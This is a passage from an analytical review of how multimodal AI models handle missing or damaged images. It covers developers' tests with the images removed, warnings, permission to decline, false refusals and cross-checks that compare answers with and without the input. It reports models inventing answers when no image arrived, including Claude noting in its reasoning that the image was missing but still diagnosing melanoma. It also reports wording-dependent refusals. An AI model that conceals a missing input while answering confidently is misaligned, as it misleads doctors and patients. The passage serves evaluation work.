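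Newer benchmark studies often include a run without images, but their prompts differ. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tells the model that no image is available, while *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, removes the image and leaves the prompt unchanged. If other models react as GPT-5.1 did, saying that the image is missing will make a benchmark look harder to guess than it is. Both also test models with the question hidden and the answer options left in place, because language models can do surprisingly well on multiple-choice tests from the options alone.

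### The case for using context

Commentators disagreed about what the study by Asadi and colleagues shows. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the study "damning" and took the X-ray result as a sign that something is deeply wrong. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed*, a commentary from April 2026, rejects the popular reading that models bypass vision altogether and blames tests that can be passed by reasoning from text.

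The results mostly support the commentary. A score without images shows what a model can do with only text, but not what it relies on when it has both. Asadi and colleagues agree that models use images, but claim that current tests often can't show when they do.

Using context is also legitimate. Radiologists read X-rays with the patient's age, symptoms and history at hand, and would do worse without them. If the notes mention a fever and a cough, pneumonia is more likely, so a model that ignored the notes and relied only on the X-ray would make more mistakes.

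Some diagnoses in Vohra's tests might be defensible on these grounds. Melanoma is more common among older white men in the United States, and sarcoidosis among Black adults. Vohra points out that prejudice learned in training and accurate information about how common a disease is would produce the same pattern, and does not try to separate them.

Claude's melanoma diagnoses are hard to defend as good guesses, however. Most moles are harmless, including those of 65-year-old white men, so the best guess without a picture is a benign mole. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 requests for a man of this description but in only 5 of 100 for a white woman of the same age, a far larger gap than any real difference in risk. And when Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined every time, though changing the noun would not remove knowledge of how common melanoma is. GPT-5.4's most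 common diagnosis stayed the same after that change, so its answers may depend more on a stable idea of who gets which disease.

### A higher score or an admission

The prompt that produces the most correct answers without images is more useful to a benchmark designer, because it reveals more of the questions that can be answered from the text alone. But the doctor at the hospital asked what the X-ray shows, and an answer that conceals the failed upload is misleading even when it happens to be right. Asadi and colleagues argue that a model should decline in this situation and ask for the missing image.

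Accuracy matters too, but GPT-5.1's 43.8% on MicroVQA would not be high enough to justify answering. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is wrong more often than right does better by declining. In medicine, a wrong answer often does more harm than a right one does good. A benchmark that gives zero for both a wrong answer and an admission that the image is missing rewards guessing, so a higher recovered share on it could mean that the prompt made the model more likely to guess.

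The hospital could also ask the model to state clearly that no X-ray arrived, then give an estimate from the notes, labeled as an estimate. The doctor would still get everything the notes could offer and could send the X-ray again.

The label has to reach whoever uses the answer, though. In 62 of its 94 melanoma diagnoses, Claude wrote in its reasoning that there was no image but still filled in the diagnosis field. A doctor who read the reasoning would have noticed the problem, but software that copied only the diagnosis into the patient's record would have left out the warning.

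## Whether models notice a damaged input, and whether a warning helps

In most of its melanoma diagnoses, Claude stated in its reasoning that it had no image but gave the diagnosis anyway. Noticing a problem and reporting it are evidently different abilities. Supporters of written warnings hope that an instruction will get the model to act on what it has noticed. Skeptics reply that an instruction to be careful with a bad X-ray won't help a model that can't tell the X-ray is bad.

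### Developers' tests with images removed

AI companies have begun to test whether their models admit that an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, describes a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI removed all the charts and measured how often the models responded deceptively. The rate was 87% for o3, an older reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

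This improvement came from training, not prompting. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The CharXiv test closely resembles one of these exercises, so the 9% may not hold for other kinds of questions. GPT-5 gave Asadi's team a full report of clear lungs even though they had sent no X-ray, but they may have used different reasoning settings. Charts may also be an easy case, because models decline more often when a question requires reading something off the image.

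OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with GPT-5.2 in December, repeated the test on two newer models, this time measuring how often a model attempted an answer.

| CharXiv without the charts | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

The strict prompts included instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this instruction cannot mention the missing chart, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had prioritized the instruction over declining to answer. But the strict format explains only part of the change. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer more often than GPT-5.1 by 54.5 percentage points with strict prompts and by about 20 points with lenient ones.

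The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the measure seems to have changed. If a model wrote that no chart had arrived and then gave an estimate, its answer would presumably count as an attempt in the December test but might not have counted as deception in the August test.

General honesty scores can hide this kind of failure. In the same December report, the deception rate in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, while the missing-chart results got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception rates for a sample of ordinary conversations, which the new model continued from the last reply. Failed uploads are probably rare in such a sample, so a model could handle them badly without raising the overall rate much.

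The GPT-5.4 report also covers HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, on which GPT-5.4 asked for additional context much less often than GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI, this made its answers more precise when it already had enough information, but it did worse when information might be missing. HealthBench scores whole conversations, so this is only weak evidence about images, but a doctor whose upload failed would need the model to ask for more information, which GPT-5.4 does less often.

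*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broader test of 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, such as a blank where the patient's history should be. Mythos Preview avoided inventing content in 93.8% of cases and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 in 80.8%. Anthropic reports 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, but that model made the melanoma diagnoses. An average over 500 varied prompts is a poor guide to how a model handles the one prompt a clinic sends repeatedly. Unfilled placeholders may also be easier to notice than a missing image, because they leave a visible gap in the text.

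### Explicit signs that something is missing

OpenAI's tests with broken web browsing suggest that a visible sign of failure can help. In the December version, every call to the browsing tool returned an error message, which served roughly the same purpose as a status line for a missing image. GPT-5.2's deception rate was 9.1%, far below its rates with missing charts and almost the same as GPT-5.1's 9.4%.

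The tasks differ in other ways, though, and a sign that a tool has failed is not always enough. In the August report, the tools were either disabled or returned error codes, and o3 was deceptive 61% of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained on broken tools, was deceptive 11% of the time. A model may need to learn how to respond to an error message before the message helps much.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that guardrails in the surrounding software explain why the companies' consumer apps report missing images more often than the APIs do. A false count of one attachment seemed to disable this protection. They didn't try a true count, but "Number of attachments: 0" would be an obvious line to test, and any program that sends files to a model could generate it.

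OpenAI's removed-chart test and Anthropic's missing-context test cover missing inputs, not damaged ones. Software can detect a missing image by counting files, but a blurred image arrives as a normal attachment, and the model has to judge how far to trust it. A good score for reporting missing inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model would report blur.

### What a warning could add

A warning can raise accuracy without adding any information about the patient. Suppose a careful reader could answer 70% of questions about fluid on the lung correctly from the notes alone, and the X-ray is so noisy that reading it is no better than tossing a coin. A model that relies on the X-ray will score 50%. If a warning makes it ignore the X-ray and read the notes well, its score will rise by 20 points to 70%.

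How much a perfect reader would gain depends on whether the damage is visible. Write T for the notes, V for the image that arrives, D for the fact that it is damaged, and Y for the correct answer. If the damage is obvious from the image, D adds nothing:

P(Y | T, V, D) = P(Y | T, V).

A warning can then only help a real model that fails to use what it has. The ceiling A* stays the same.

In a system that converts every input to text, the model that answers may be unable to detect damage to the original. If a captioning model writes "The lungs are clear" from a blurred scan, the next model receives an ordinary sentence, and even a perfect model would trust it too much. A warning that the scan was blurred gives the next model new information, which lets it give the caption less weight and raises the best accuracy it can achieve. Warnings might therefore be most valuable in these systems, provided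 that the software checks the scan before the captioning model describes it.

The hospital could also add a general warning to every request, such as "The image may be damaged". This is much weaker than a warning about one scan, because the model still has to find the damage itself.

A warning about a particular scan needs a reliable detector, and ordinary measures of image quality may flag the wrong scans. A detector that imitates human judgments of quality would often flag images the model can read, such as the heavily compressed ones in Saxena's tests, and miss some that it can't read.

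### Warnings and permission to decline in practice

The work on borrowed video and sound comes closest to testing a warning about unreliable inputs. When OneLLM was given a speaker's real words but someone else's voice and face, a prompt describing the borrowed inputs as approximate raised its MOSI score by 20 points. But the added prompt had raised the score by 19 points even when there was nothing to warn about, which leaves about one point for the warning itself.

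Other changes to the prompt have not reliably helped either, including Saxena's step-by-step reasoning, Zhang's instruction to check the image, and the notice to GPT-5.1 that its image was missing. None of these prompts included a warning that a supplied image was damaged, so a well-worded warning might still do better, but these results make that hard to assume.

Letting models decline has a clearer effect, though mainly on how often they answer. GPT-5.2's answer rate on questions with missing charts was 35 percentage points lower with lenient output requirements than with strict ones, but it still answered more than half the time. GPT-5.1's rate was almost identical under both. OpenAI does not say whether the strict and lenient prompts used the same questions, but GPT-5.1's results suggest that the questions were about equally likely to prompt an answer.

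Vohra's diagnosis form shows a similar limit. Models could leave it blank, but a single sentence about the patient sometimes made them fill it in.

When an image is missing, declining to answer is usually right, so a higher refusal rate is an improvement. But a damaged input can often still be used. Annotators could answer questions about nearly all the damaged videos in Yang's test, so a model that declined those questions would miss answers it could have found. The prompt also has to allow a refusal. Software that asks whether there is fluid on the lung should accept "cannot assess" as well as "yes" and "no".

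### Effects of rewording alone

Adding a warning also changes the wording of a prompt, and rewording alone can affect a model's answers. Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues (2025), in *Surprisingly Fragile*, measured this effect on two older models, OFASys and Unified-IO 2. They kept the images intact and reworded the questions by translating them into Russian and back, using a small paraphrasing model, or having a general language model write ten new versions of each question. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference answer.

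| Questions about images | OFASys | Unified-IO 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.465 | 0.688 |
| Translated to Russian and back | 0.405 | 0.555 |
| Paraphrasing model | 0.400 | 0.494 |
| General language model | 0.383 | 0.347 |

Unified-IO 2 lost half its score when the general language model reworded the questions, partly because some of the paraphrases changed the meaning. One paraphrase of "What is the person holding?" was "what is the person's clutch?", which most people would also find hard to answer. The scoring also exaggerates the damage. On BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, Unified-IO 2 fell only from 0.981 to 0.927, and OFASys hardly changed.

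Stewart and colleagues remedied this with further training on paraphrased questions. Current chat models have seen far more varied instructions than these two models and are probably less fragile. Even so, anyone testing a warning needs a comparison prompt with an equally long sentence that contains no warning. Otherwise, an effect of the wording could be mistaken for an effect of the advice.

### False refusals

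A model can score perfectly on a removed-image test by declining every question, including those with good images. The tables of deception results in OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 reports do not show how often the models refuse questions about the same charts when the images are present. The GPT-5 report also gives results for AbstentionBench, a set of mostly unanswerable questions. GPT-5 scored 0.53 and o3 scored 0.44 on recall, which is the share of unanswerable questions a model declines and also does not count refusals of answerable ones.

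False refusals matter because most inputs are intact. The model that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline missed only 6% of bad images but refused 22% of good ones. Suppose a hospital used a model with those rates on 10,000 X-rays, of which 200 failed to upload. It would catch 188 of the failures but also refuse 2,156 of the 9,800 good X-rays. Only 8% of its refusals would be justified, so doctors would soon ignore them.

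Those rates come from training, but a warning could cause the same problem if it made a model more cautious about everything. A simpler option for missing files is for the hospital's software to count the attachments before calling the model and stop if there are none. This catches every missing file and refuses no good X-rays. The model's judgment then matters only for damaged or wrong files.

### Comparing answers with and without the input

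A system could also check from outside whether a model is using its input. Asadi and colleagues suggest giving this job to an orchestrator, a program that passes questions to several specialized models and compares their answers. In outline, the check works like this:

1. The orchestrator asks the question with the image attached.
2. It asks again without the image.
3. It asks again with the question reworded, or with the case altered in some way that should change the answer, for instance by attaching another patient's scan.
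4. If the answers don't depend on the image, it treats the original answer as a mirage.

They report that a companion study used such a protocol on vision-language models for heart imaging and checked findings from one kind of input against another. The individual models produced mirages about as often as the frontier models did on Phantom-0. The combined system produced none and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

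This is the most encouraging result for any method that does not modify the models, but the short description omits the number of cases and how often the system rejected a sound answer. The number of cases matters because a system that produces no mirages in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 200 trials, that would be 1.5%.

The comparison is also weak when a question has few possible answers. Suppose one in five X-rays shows fluid, and the model always answers "no fluid" without an image. A model that read every X-ray perfectly would match the blind run in 80% of cases, so a rule that rejected every matching answer would reject most of its correct readings. Even on MicroVQA, with five options per question, a model that answered every question correctly would match GPT-5.1's blind answers 43.8% of the time.

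Comparing many cases avoids this. If a hospital runs 200 X-rays with and without the images and the answers almost never change, something is wrong with the model or with the software that sends the images. Asadi and colleagues recommend looking at the spread of answers this way. It would reveal a software update that silently dropped every image, but not a single failed upload.

Asking for details helps with individual cases, because invented details tend to vary. When three models were asked to identify a celestial object in a missing picture, they answered Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a missing newspaper image as Spanish in one reasoning setting and Chinese in another. Disagreement this large between two runs is a good reason to look for a missing file. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the model saw anything, because some invented answers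 are consistent. Claude, for example, would usually have given the melanoma diagnosis again if asked a second time.

Damaged inputs are the hardest case for this method because it can detect when a model ignored an input, but not when the model misread it. In the driving tests, it might have shown that GPT-4o was ignoring the images, since GPT-4o did equally well with black ones. But Qwen2-VL-72B's answers depended on the pictures from crashed cameras, so many of its wrong answers would have passed. Rewording the question might catch some of these, although rewording also changes a fragile model's answers about clear images.

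The method at least doubles the number of model calls, and it requires even more if each version has to run several times. That may be practical for an X-ray but not for a live video stream.

### An experiment with all three kinds of input

None of these results shows whether a warning helps a model use a damaged image. A direct test would take one set of questions and prepare each in three versions: with a clean image, with a corrupted image and with no image. Several current models would answer every version under each of these prompts:

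| Text added to the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| A neutral sentence of the same length | Measures the effect of rewording |
| "The image may be damaged or missing" | Tests whether the model can find the problem itself |
| An accurate note on this image's condition | Tests whether being told helps |
| The same note, with permission to decline | Measures the effect of permission |

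Some clean images should also come with a false note that they are damaged. The note shouldn't affect the answers of a model that checks the image, but a model that just follows the note will start declining to answer or do worse. The corrupted images should include some that people can still read, where declining is a mistake, and some that nobody can read.

Each answer needs to be scored as right, wrong or declined. Invented figures for 1,000 corrupted images illustrate why accuracy alone is not enough.

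| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| Warning, declines at random | 450 | 300 | 250 | 60% |
| Warning, declines mostly when wrong | 570 | 180 | 250 | 76% |

Both warnings lower the number of right answers and produce the same number of refusals, but only the last model refuses more often when its answer is likely to be wrong.

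Which result is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining to answer does neither, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). For k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the last row is clearly best, with 390 more right answers than wrong ones. For k = 4 the threshold is 80%, and all three results are worse than declining every question.

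The test also needs enough questions. If a warning changes whether the answer is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about one point with 1,000 questions and nearly two with the 273 in SCEval. A three-point gain would be fairly convincing with 1,000 questions but could easily be luck with 273.
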